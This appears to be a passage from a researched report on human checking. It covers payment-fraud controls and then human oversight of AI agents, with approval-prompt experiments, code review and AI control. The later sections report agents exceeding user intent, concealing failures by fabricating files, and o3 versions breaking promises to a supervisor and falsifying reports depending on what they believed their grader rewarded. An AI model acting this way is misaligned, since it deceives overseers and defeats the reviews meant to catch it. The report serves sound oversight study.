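The main drawback of a waiting period is that it delays genuine payments. A company can avoid much of this delay by starting the period when it first records a supplier's bank details, often weeks before the first invoice is due.

### Limits and approved-payee lists

With an approved-payee list, the software refuses to pay any account not on the list, so even a clerk who is completely convinced by someone impersonating an executive cannot send the money. Adding an account should require a callback and a second approver, because otherwise an attacker will ask the clerk to add one.

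Some savings accounts let customers move money only to one nominated account, so they work like a list with a single entry. Firms that responded to the consultation in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) said that fraud on these accounts was low, and attributed this partly to the checks that providers make on the nominated account. A company pays many more accounts, so it should expect a smaller benefit.

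A payment limit caps how much money a deceived employee can send. If all five receiving accounts in the Arup fraud were new to the company, a limit of HK$10 million on total payments to new accounts in any seven days would have kept the loss near that amount instead of about HK$200 million. A limit on each transfer would have been less effective, because the fraudsters could have asked for more transfers.

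Companies can also restrict where their money goes. Payments to accounts abroad made up 69.8 per cent of the value of all payment fraud in Ireland in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025*. A business with no foreign suppliers loses little by blocking such payments if its bank offers the option, which Choice Escrow's bank did not.

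Among genuine deals, lists and limits mostly hinder the unusual ones, so staff need a way to raise a limit. The increase should take effect only after a hold. Without the hold, an attacker will include a reason to raise the limit in the false story.

### Account-name checks

In an account-name check, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name on the payment matches the account number. In 2019, the UK regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce this check, called Confirmation of Payee. The regulator later estimated its effect on the kinds of fraud that a name check might prevent.

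| Change from July–September 2020 | Value of fraud | Number of frauds |
|---|---|---|
| To July–September 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| To October–December 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| To January–March 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| To April–June 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The Payment Systems Regulator compared the fraud received by banks with the check and banks without it. This probably overstated the benefit, because the gap would also widen if criminals moved their accounts to banks without the check. The regulator saw signs of such movement. Banks without the check handled less than 5 per cent of transactions but received 15 to 20 per cent of the relevant fraud by value. Four payment firms also told the regulator that the benefits were shrinking as criminals learned to persuade customers to ignore the warnings.

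The regulator therefore extended the check to about 400 more firms, at an estimated cost of £20 million a year. It expected this to prevent fraud worth £6.5 million to £19 million a year, which it thought was an underestimate. The check now covers more than 99 per cent of payments on the UK's main instant payment system, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

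UK losses to frauds that divert money from the person the victim meant to pay fell from about £160 million to £139 million in 2025. The name check may have helped, but so may banks' other measures. A match shows only who holds the account, and UK Finance reports that losses to payees who were correctly named but dishonest rose by 35 per cent to £437 million.

This is a serious gap when the attacker poses as an executive. A fake chief executive can order a payment to a company the fraudsters control, and the name will match. The check is much more useful when a criminal poses as a known supplier and gives a new account number.

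Payment firms in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since 9 October 2025. The Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible results: match, close match, no match and verification not possible. After a close match, the payer sees the real account name. After no match, the bank must warn the payer that the money might go to someone else, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025).

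The payer can still go ahead after a mismatch, because it does not automatically block the payment, as KIR, the Polish clearing house, confirms in *Poles see VoP as additional protection against transfer errors and fraud* (2026). A clerk who believes the request therefore gets only a warning, which a convincing caller can explain away.

False alarms make payee-check warnings easier to ignore. In France, 80 per cent of the first 180 million checks produced a match or partial match, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*, which leaves about 36 million that did not. At the same rate, a company with 20,000 payments a year, four of them fraudulent, would see 4,000 such results. Even if all four frauds were among them, only one result in a thousand would be a fraud. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* attributes false alarms to aliases, shortened names and inconsistent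 matching rules, and warns that frequent mismatches lead people to ignore later ones.

These were early results, and payers do find the check useful. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes a survey in which 68 per cent of people in Latvia had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped to prevent an incorrect transfer. People cannot always tell a fraud from a typing error, so the survey does not measure how much fraud the check prevented.

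A company can enforce the warning by blocking any payment to a new account whose name does not match until a colleague has made a callback. It should also correct existing suppliers' names in its records so that mismatches are rare enough to investigate.

### From "approve" prompts to number matching

Login systems show how to redesign a step that people complete by habit. Many companies add a second check after the password, in which the employee only has to tap a button in a phone app to approve the login. In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent a request to the contractor's phone, and eventually the contractor accepted one.

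Approval fatigue is approving requests with less and less scrutiny because there are so many, but some people approve even the first one. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1 per cent of users did so. If an attacker had the passwords of 100 employees, each with a 1 per cent chance of approving, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would let the attacker in.

With number matching, the login screen shows a two-digit number and the employee must type it into the app. Someone who is not logging in has no number to type, and a random guess would be right only about one time in 100. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for these prompts in 2023.

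The new step works better because it needs information the employee normally has only when the login is their own. It does not ask them to be more careful. Making a clerk type the account number from a supplier's file, as suggested earlier, applies the same idea to payments.

Number matching still fails if the employee is fully deceived. An attacker can phone, pose as the IT department and read out the number for the employee to enter. According to UK Finance, criminals in the UK already do something similar with card payments by persuading people to reveal the one-time passcodes their banks send them.

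### Login keys that will not work on a false site

A login key removes this opening because the employee has no code to give away. The key may be a small device that plugs into a computer, or a passkey stored on a phone or laptop. It holds a separate secret for each website. When the employee logs in, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the site it is really connected to, and the key signs the result. A false site has a different address, so the key has no matching secret and produces nothing the real site would accept.

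In the summer of 2022, very similar attacks targeted Twilio, a communications company, and Cloudflare, an internet company. Twilio employees entered their details on a fake login page, and the attackers reached customer data. Three Cloudflare employees also entered their passwords on a fake page, but the attackers could not log in because Cloudflare required physical security keys. Google said in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing of its employees' work accounts since it began requiring keys in early 2017. Neither case is a controlled trial, but the Cloudflare attack is strong evidence because the employees were deceived and the control still worked.

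Physical keys typically cost $25 to $50, and each person needs a spare. At $30 a key, two keys each for 1,000 employees would cost $60,000. Passkeys on existing devices cost less to issue. Neither stops a clerk who has logged in properly from paying a fraudster, and neither helps much if the login page still accepts a password and a texted code instead.

### Exceptions, account recovery and help desks

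People lose keys and phones, and somebody then has to decide whether to let them back in. Biometric Update's *Deepfake threats exploiting the trust inside corporate systems* describes a common arrangement in which, when an automated check fails, the help desk puts the employee on a video call with their manager, who confirms their identity. This brings back the human judgement that the key was meant to replace. The article draws on a report from Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, but the weakness is clear without the report.

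The attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer shows how much damage an impersonation can do. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, told Parliament that the attackers got in on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation" (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). They "appeared as an individual, with their details", and the entry also involved a third party. The company noticed two days later.

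Marks and Spencer had password controls and a second login check. It shut down many systems to contain the attack and lost roughly £10 million in profit each week it could not sell online. It estimated the total loss at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. When Norman described how the attackers got in, he mentioned neither a help desk nor AI, so his account is not evidence about cloned voices.

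Norman said that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker "has only to be lucky once". If each person needed help with a login once every two years, staff would handle about 100 requests every working day and would find it very hard to pick out an impostor by ear.

A company should therefore treat a lost key like a change of bank details. The employee can use a spare key or show identification in person. If neither is possible, the help desk should phone them on a number already on file, and the software should refuse the reset until staff have recorded the check. The software should also alert the employee's other devices and block the new login from releasing payments for a day. Outside contractors who reset logins need to follow the same procedure. Some employees will lose a day's work, but that is a small loss compared with the one at Marks and Spencer.

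### The case for leaving room for judgement

Fixed rules delay honest people. Frontier Economics reports particular concern about business payments, where a hold can disrupt payroll, supply chains or a property purchase. A consumer group described how a frozen account harmed a customer who could hardly leave home and relied on online banking. Nobody knows how common such problems are, because the payment firms did not provide comparable figures on how many genuine payments they stop. The ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays.

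Rules also cover only the frauds somebody thought of. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 went to a British bank branch to pay it another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A bank employee called the police, who arrested two people. A name check would not have helped if the account was in the roofers' own name, and the customers would probably have confirmed the payment.

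The branch was following a national scheme that trains staff to spot signs of fraud and call the police. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 a call. UK Finance does not say how many calls were false alarms. The branch staff had an important advantage over a payments clerk because they could see how the customers behaved and the fraudsters had not told them a story.

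Rules and judgement can also work together. Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* describes a case in which a name mismatch paused a $6,000 payment to a business that looked legitimate. Branch staff suggested checking its registration and insurance, and the customer came back the next day to say it was a scam.

### A comparison for 1,000 payments a month

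Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a month, 50 of them to new accounts. In one design, staff examine all 1,000 for three minutes each and confirm anything suspicious by callback. They notice 60 per cent of frauds and wrongly flag 10 per cent of genuine payments. In the other design, the software holds the 50 payments to new accounts for a day and a colleague confirms each one by callback.

A callback takes 15 minutes and exposes 90 per cent of the frauds it is used on. Ninety of every 100 fraud attempts use a new account. These rates are illustrative.

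| | Examine all 1,000 | Hold and confirm 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time each month | 75 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Genuine payments delayed each month | About 100 | About 50 |
| Missed frauds using new accounts (of 90) | 41 | 9 |
| Missed frauds using existing accounts (of 10) | 5 | 10 |
| All missed frauds (of 100) | 46 | 19 |

The hold misses less than half as many frauds and takes a sixth of the time. Staff examining every payment would have to notice 90 per cent of frauds to miss as few, a far higher rate than people achieved in most of the experiments described earlier.

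The hold misses every fraud that uses an existing account, such as an inflated invoice from a real supplier. If attackers learned about the hold and switched to such frauds, its advantage would shrink. It would stop more frauds than the other design only while more than 60 per cent of attempts used new accounts.

The company could use the hold and also examine the other 950 payments. Examining them would take another 71 hours a month and cost about $51,000 a year at the earlier rate of $15 per quarter-hour. Assuming, as before, 4 frauds in 20,000 payments and $500,000 a fraud, it would prevent losses of about $65,000 a year. But it would cost more than it saved if staff noticed only 40 per cent of frauds, which is quite possible when frauds are this rare. A cheaper option is to have software compare each invoice with the supplier's past ones and send staff only those that differ sharply.

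### Which judgements to leave to a person

A sensible rule is to let staff stop a payment or a login on their own judgement at any time, but never release one on that judgement alone. A mistaken stop usually causes a delay, while a mistaken release may lose the money.

Software should decide any question that a record can settle, and people should judge the rest using evidence that did not come from the person making the request.

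| Question | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Has the company paid this account before? | Software |
| Does the name match the new account? | Software, which blocks a mismatch until someone makes a callback |
| Is this really the finance director's voice? | Nobody, because a callback makes the question unnecessary |
| Does this purchase make sense for the business? | A person, who can stop the payment but not waive the other checks |
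| Can an urgent payment skip the one-day hold? | A named person with no part in the request, and only after the callback |

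## What happens when people approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many organisations supervise agents by having a person approve each risky action on their own judgement, a practice the previous section advised against for payments. That person is often the last safeguard, because some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a database, cannot be undone.

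### How an agent asks for permission

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an agent works in a loop: the model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. The software around the model can pause before an action until a person approves it.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user sees the command and can allow it once, allow similar commands without further prompts, or refuse.

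The command often leaves out what the user most needs to know. In one example, which Anthropic adapted from its internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a program's code). The agent searched the shared code repository, selected branches by name and issued a command to delete them. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer. Anyone reading the command could see that it deletes something, but to decide whether to allow it, they would also need to know which branches it matches, whether colleagues still need them and whether anyone could restore them.

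### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

An approval rate of 97 per cent does not prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were safe. Users probably rejected many harmless plans because they wanted something different. But plans are easier to judge than commands, since they come up less often and concern what the user wants done.

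To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They also ran the same commands through auto mode, which uses an AI model to block risky actions. Anthropic published the totals and the numbers caught only by the testers or only by auto mode. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures.

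| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. The testers caught just 5 per cent of those that auto mode missed, so having a person approve actions after auto mode would add very little, raising detection only to 89.6 per cent.

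Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Their attention seems to have worn off, although people who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans from August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not damage their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so nobody can calculate their d'. Even so, if developers caught three times the testers' 13.6 per cent, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

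Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

### Approval fatigue

The testers' falling refusal rate is consistent with approval fatigue, a problem that developers of AI agents acknowledge. In responses to a 2026 US government consultation on agent security, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identified it as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should be sent to a person for approval. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking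 summary.

These companies have a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, because they sell AI agents and customers like agents that interrupt them less. But the time that prompts take supports their argument. A developer who spent 15 seconds on each of 200 prompts a day would lose 50 minutes, nearly all of it reading safe commands.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A person who reviews every action and catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones will stop one or two. If an automatic check instead blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous actions and 0.4 per cent of the safe ones, and a person reviews only the blocked actions, that person will see about 49, nearly one in five of them dangerous. People are much more likely to stay alert at that rate than at one in a thousand. But one dangerous action will probably get past the check without anyone seeing it.

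The 0.4 per cent comes from Anthropic's test of an earlier version of the check, so the example combines results from two versions. That version also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible only if they review far more carefully than the testers did. For example, an organisation could require the reviewer to list what a deletion will affect and confirm that a backup exists.

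### Checking finished work

Even an engineer who lets an agent run without approval prompts has to decide whether to accept what it produces. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the checks but was wrong. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

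Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the code, as the researchers found by tracing each task step by step.

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
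| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without such targeted checks. The biggest drop was between the second and third rows, where people checked something, but only in a general way. In one task, for instance, the agent's code calculated a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A log showing that someone "tested the code" is therefore poor evidence that they tested the faulty part.

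Programming skill appeared to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company's most frequent users may not be its best reviewers.

People also fixed more silent defects after they saw their results for the first three tasks, going from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

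These detection rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Success varied from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, and some participants said they tried less hard because the stakes were low. But four of every six pieces of code were wrong, a much higher rate than most engineers would expect from a good agent. Rarer defects would probably be harder to catch, as they are in other kinds of checking.

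### When the answer is right but the method is wrong

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did routine scientific work.

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine those averages. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the laboratory accepted as correct. The researchers discovered the error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

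The laboratory's lead researcher described another error that can occur when an agent moves data between two programming languages. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. If the agent overlooks this, every label on a video of a walking fly can shift by one frame. The code runs and the graph still looks plausible, but the labels describe the wrong moments. As a simpler first check, the researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs to see whether they alternated, as they should.

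That plot is useful because it shows an expert something they already know how to judge. Complete records can be much harder to use. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

More precise instructions can prevent some of the agent's errors, but the laboratory's researchers disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. They would be doing much of the work themselves if they spelled out every step, but the agent had more room to choose a bad method if they said little.

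Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They want developers to let users click on part of a result to see how the agent produced it, and they want organisations to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. The proposals are reasonable, but the fieldwork shows only how errors can escape notice and doesn't establish how often this happens. The fruit-fly case also partly supports human review, because experts with time and a usable record found the error.

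### Experienced users interrupt more often

People may supervise agents better than their approval habits suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

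Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every step to watching for moments when they need to step in. That is plausible, and it could be a better use of their attention. However, users who no longer receive approval prompts have to interrupt to say no, so the interruption rate might rise even if they were watching no more closely. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up earlier.

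In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, sorted by an AI model, people most often stepped in to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The corrections are evidence that people were paying attention, but the data do not measure how many dangerous actions people stopped or missed.

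Interrupting also works only if the person notices the problem in time. Most turns last less than a minute, but by early 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. If an action takes effect at once, such as sending customer data to an outside address, blocking it beforehand is much safer than relying on someone to interrupt it.

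### What reversions reveal about code review

More contrary evidence comes from a software company that asked its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that the company later undid stayed about the same.

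Meanwhile, people reviewed less of the code.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers mostly dealt with the extra work by approving changes without comment. A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so these approvals don't show whether the changes were read carefully.

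The steady reversion rate is limited good news, because the rate should have risen if the company had started accepting large numbers of changes that quickly broke its product. He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of changes that needed fixes soon after the company accepted them. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught much of what people would have caught, or perhaps the human reviews had prevented few such failures.

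A company reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of writing a correction. Counting reverts therefore misses security holes that nobody has found and code that works but that nobody understands. The most recent changes have also had less time to cause trouble. Even if the share of changes reverted stays steady, the number of failures rises with the number of changes. If 1 per cent of changes need reverting, a company that goes from 10,000 changes to 31,000 will revert 310 instead of 100.

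The decline in human review extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, AI-assisted code received 36 per cent as many human comments per thousand lines as code had received in early 2024, when the researchers could detect no AI-assisted changes. Other code received 46 per cent as many, so AI authorship is probably not the only cause of the decline, though some of that code may have been unmarked AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review.

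A company could check how good its reviews are by having a second engineer re-examine a random sample of approved changes without seeing the first review. It could also test reviewers with proposed changes that contain known defects.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The rule does not cover most coding agents, and the Act's credit-scoring category explicitly excludes software for detecting financial fraud.

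The design must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

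Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to match a passer-by's face against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. EU or national law can also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, even though a false match could do great harm in those settings. Requiring separate checks is important because the nurses described earlier almost always double-checked medicines but hardly ever did so independently.

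The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part of Article 14. In the earlier experiment with two-person crews, training about the bias made people less likely to follow bad advice but no better at noticing what the automation had failed to report. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could comply without knowing whether its overseers catch any.

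### Whether such rules do more harm than good

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it gives a government a reason to adopt a faulty system that it would otherwise have had to reject. Green proposed that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. He wanted the public to be able to review and reject their case.

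Supporters of oversight can reply that Article 14 places duties on the developer as well as requiring a person at the end of the process. Johann Laux of the University of Oxford accepts that overseers are unreliable, but in 2023 he proposed that institutions plan for this, for example by making some decisions collectively and requiring overseers to justify theirs. Passi and Singh also consider human oversight necessary, because agents will sometimes fail even as they improve. These arguments support well-designed oversight but don't provide the evidence Green demanded that a particular arrangement works. Anthropic's experiment is the kind of test he wanted, and it suggests routine approval prompts would fail.

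In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. Passi and Singh apply the idea to AI agents, and cite OpenAI's assurance to users of its agent that "you're always in control".

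The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had little say in how Uber designed the car or staffed the test, but was partly at fault for choosing to watch a television programme.

Excusing overseers from all responsibility would not help either, because people tend to check more carefully when they expect individual feedback on their work. An organisation can hold an engineer responsible for skipping a two-minute backup check required by a written procedure. Blaming the engineer for approving one bad command among 200 in a day is much harder to justify, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous one.

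## Judging human oversight of an AI system that may itself deceive

An AI agent that deletes the wrong files by accident does nothing to hide the mistake from the engineer reviewing its work. AI control refers to safety measures meant to work even if the AI system is trying to defeat them. Some of these measures send suspicious cases to a person, who faces the same problems as a payments clerk or an engineer approving commands, though some are worse and others are easier to manage.

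*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. It separates overseers' sensitivity to errors from their response bias (much the same as the criterion). Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. An overseer who can't tell a sound database change from a harmful one needs better evidence or more expertise, while one who sees the problem but hesitates to hold up a colleague's project needs more authority.

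Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody can measure how well people detect unfair decisions without choosing a standard of fairness. Similarly, before an organisation can count hits and misses in detecting deception, it has to decide, for example, whether a report that leaves out a failed test is deceptive.

A reviewer's measured sensitivity (d') applies only to the kinds of deception in the test. This limit matters more with AI than in medicine, because tumours do not adapt to what radiologists can detect. If training rewards an AI system for work that reviewers approve, its remaining errors may increasingly be ones that reviewers do not notice.

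### When nothing looks wrong

Undetectable fakes are a smaller problem for a reviewer checking what an AI agent did than for a clerk listening to a cloned voice. The clerk has only the voice to go on, while the reviewer can compare the agent's report with its commands, files and test results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files, and recommends checking agents' summaries against the raw logs. Like calling back on a known number, this check uses evidence that the possible deceiver did not supply, as long as the agent cannot write or edit the logs.

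The problem is bigger when people must judge whether an AI system's work is any good. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations often adopt AI to do better than human experts, then ask those experts to oversee it. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65 per cent of one set of advanced science questions, while the leading AI model in 2026 scores about 94 per cent.

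If an expert and a system with those scores make independent errors, the system will be right in about 89 per cent of the cases where only one of them is. An expert who learns this will sensibly start to defer to the system. That works well if the system's errors are unintentional, but it leaves little protection if the system is deceptive.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could not write a large hospital's timetable can still confirm that it puts no surgeon in two places at once. Organisations should therefore ask reviewers to check specific claims of this kind, and not treat their approval as evidence about work they cannot follow.

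### One harmful action every 200 working days

The rarity of harmful actions is a much bigger problem here than in most of the jobs described so far. Suppose a reviewer sees 500 actions in an eight-hour day and one action in 100,000 is harmful. The reviewer will have less than a minute for each action and will see a harmful one about once every 200 working days.

The radiologists in the screening experiment missed 30 per cent of cancers when about 1 per cent of cases had cancer. Harmful actions in this example are a thousand times rarer than cancer was in that experiment. Nobody can infer from those results how many harmful actions the reviewer would miss, but the table shows the effect of different catch rates. The lowest rate is the share of clearly dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's approval experiment.

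| Harmful actions caught | Working days between catches | Working days between misses |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 286 | 667 |
| 40% | 500 | 333 |
| 13.6% | 1,471 | 231 |

Even a reviewer who caught 70 per cent of harmful actions would go more than a year between catches. If they also flagged 1 per cent of safe actions, they would raise about 1,430 false alarms for every harmful action they caught.

Because harmful actions are rare, it is also hard to tell whether the reviewer is any good. In a year of 250 working days, there is a 29 per cent chance that no harmful action will arrive, and a reviewer who approved everything would then have a perfect record. Collecting 30 real cases would take about 24 years. Seeded tests are the only practical way to measure the catch rate, and two a week would provide 80 in the 200 working days it takes, on average, for one real case to arrive.

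Harmful actions may be common across the organisation even though each reviewer hardly ever sees one. With 100 reviewers doing this job, a harmful action would come up for review every two working days.

### Why a good record means less

Reliance on automation is probably a stronger threat here too. Moray and Inagaki argue for checking a reliable system less often, but their argument depends on past failures being a fair guide to future ones. That may not hold for a system that behaves differently when it expects a different reward.

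Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model that tries to get a high score from the grader behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Overseers therefore cannot use a good record under those conditions to distinguish the two.

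To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete a coding task.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each one broke its promise.

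| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The last column is the most worrying. A reviewer who tested both versions only when they believed that honesty was to their advantage would conclude that the later version was more trustworthy, because it broke its promise in 9 per cent of tries, compared with 24 per cent for the earlier one. In the other condition, the later version was far less trustworthy than the earlier one.

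A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. But the tests used unfinished versions of one model, so the percentages do not describe a product that people use. The trend was also weaker in some of the coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that some other difference between the documents favoured the grader. Still, the experiment shows that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes its grader rewards, and that this dependence can grow during training.

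Højmark and colleagues classify a monitor that watches a model at work as a kind of grader. If a model also treats a human reviewer as a grader, its good record under review is a reason to keep the review. That record is much weaker evidence that the organisation could safely remove the reviewer or that the reviewer could safely be less vigilant.

### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. But the agent now does the work that used to exercise those abilities, and long runs of routine approvals encourage people to approve quickly. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success in further training, that training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would give reviewers even less reason to look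 closely.

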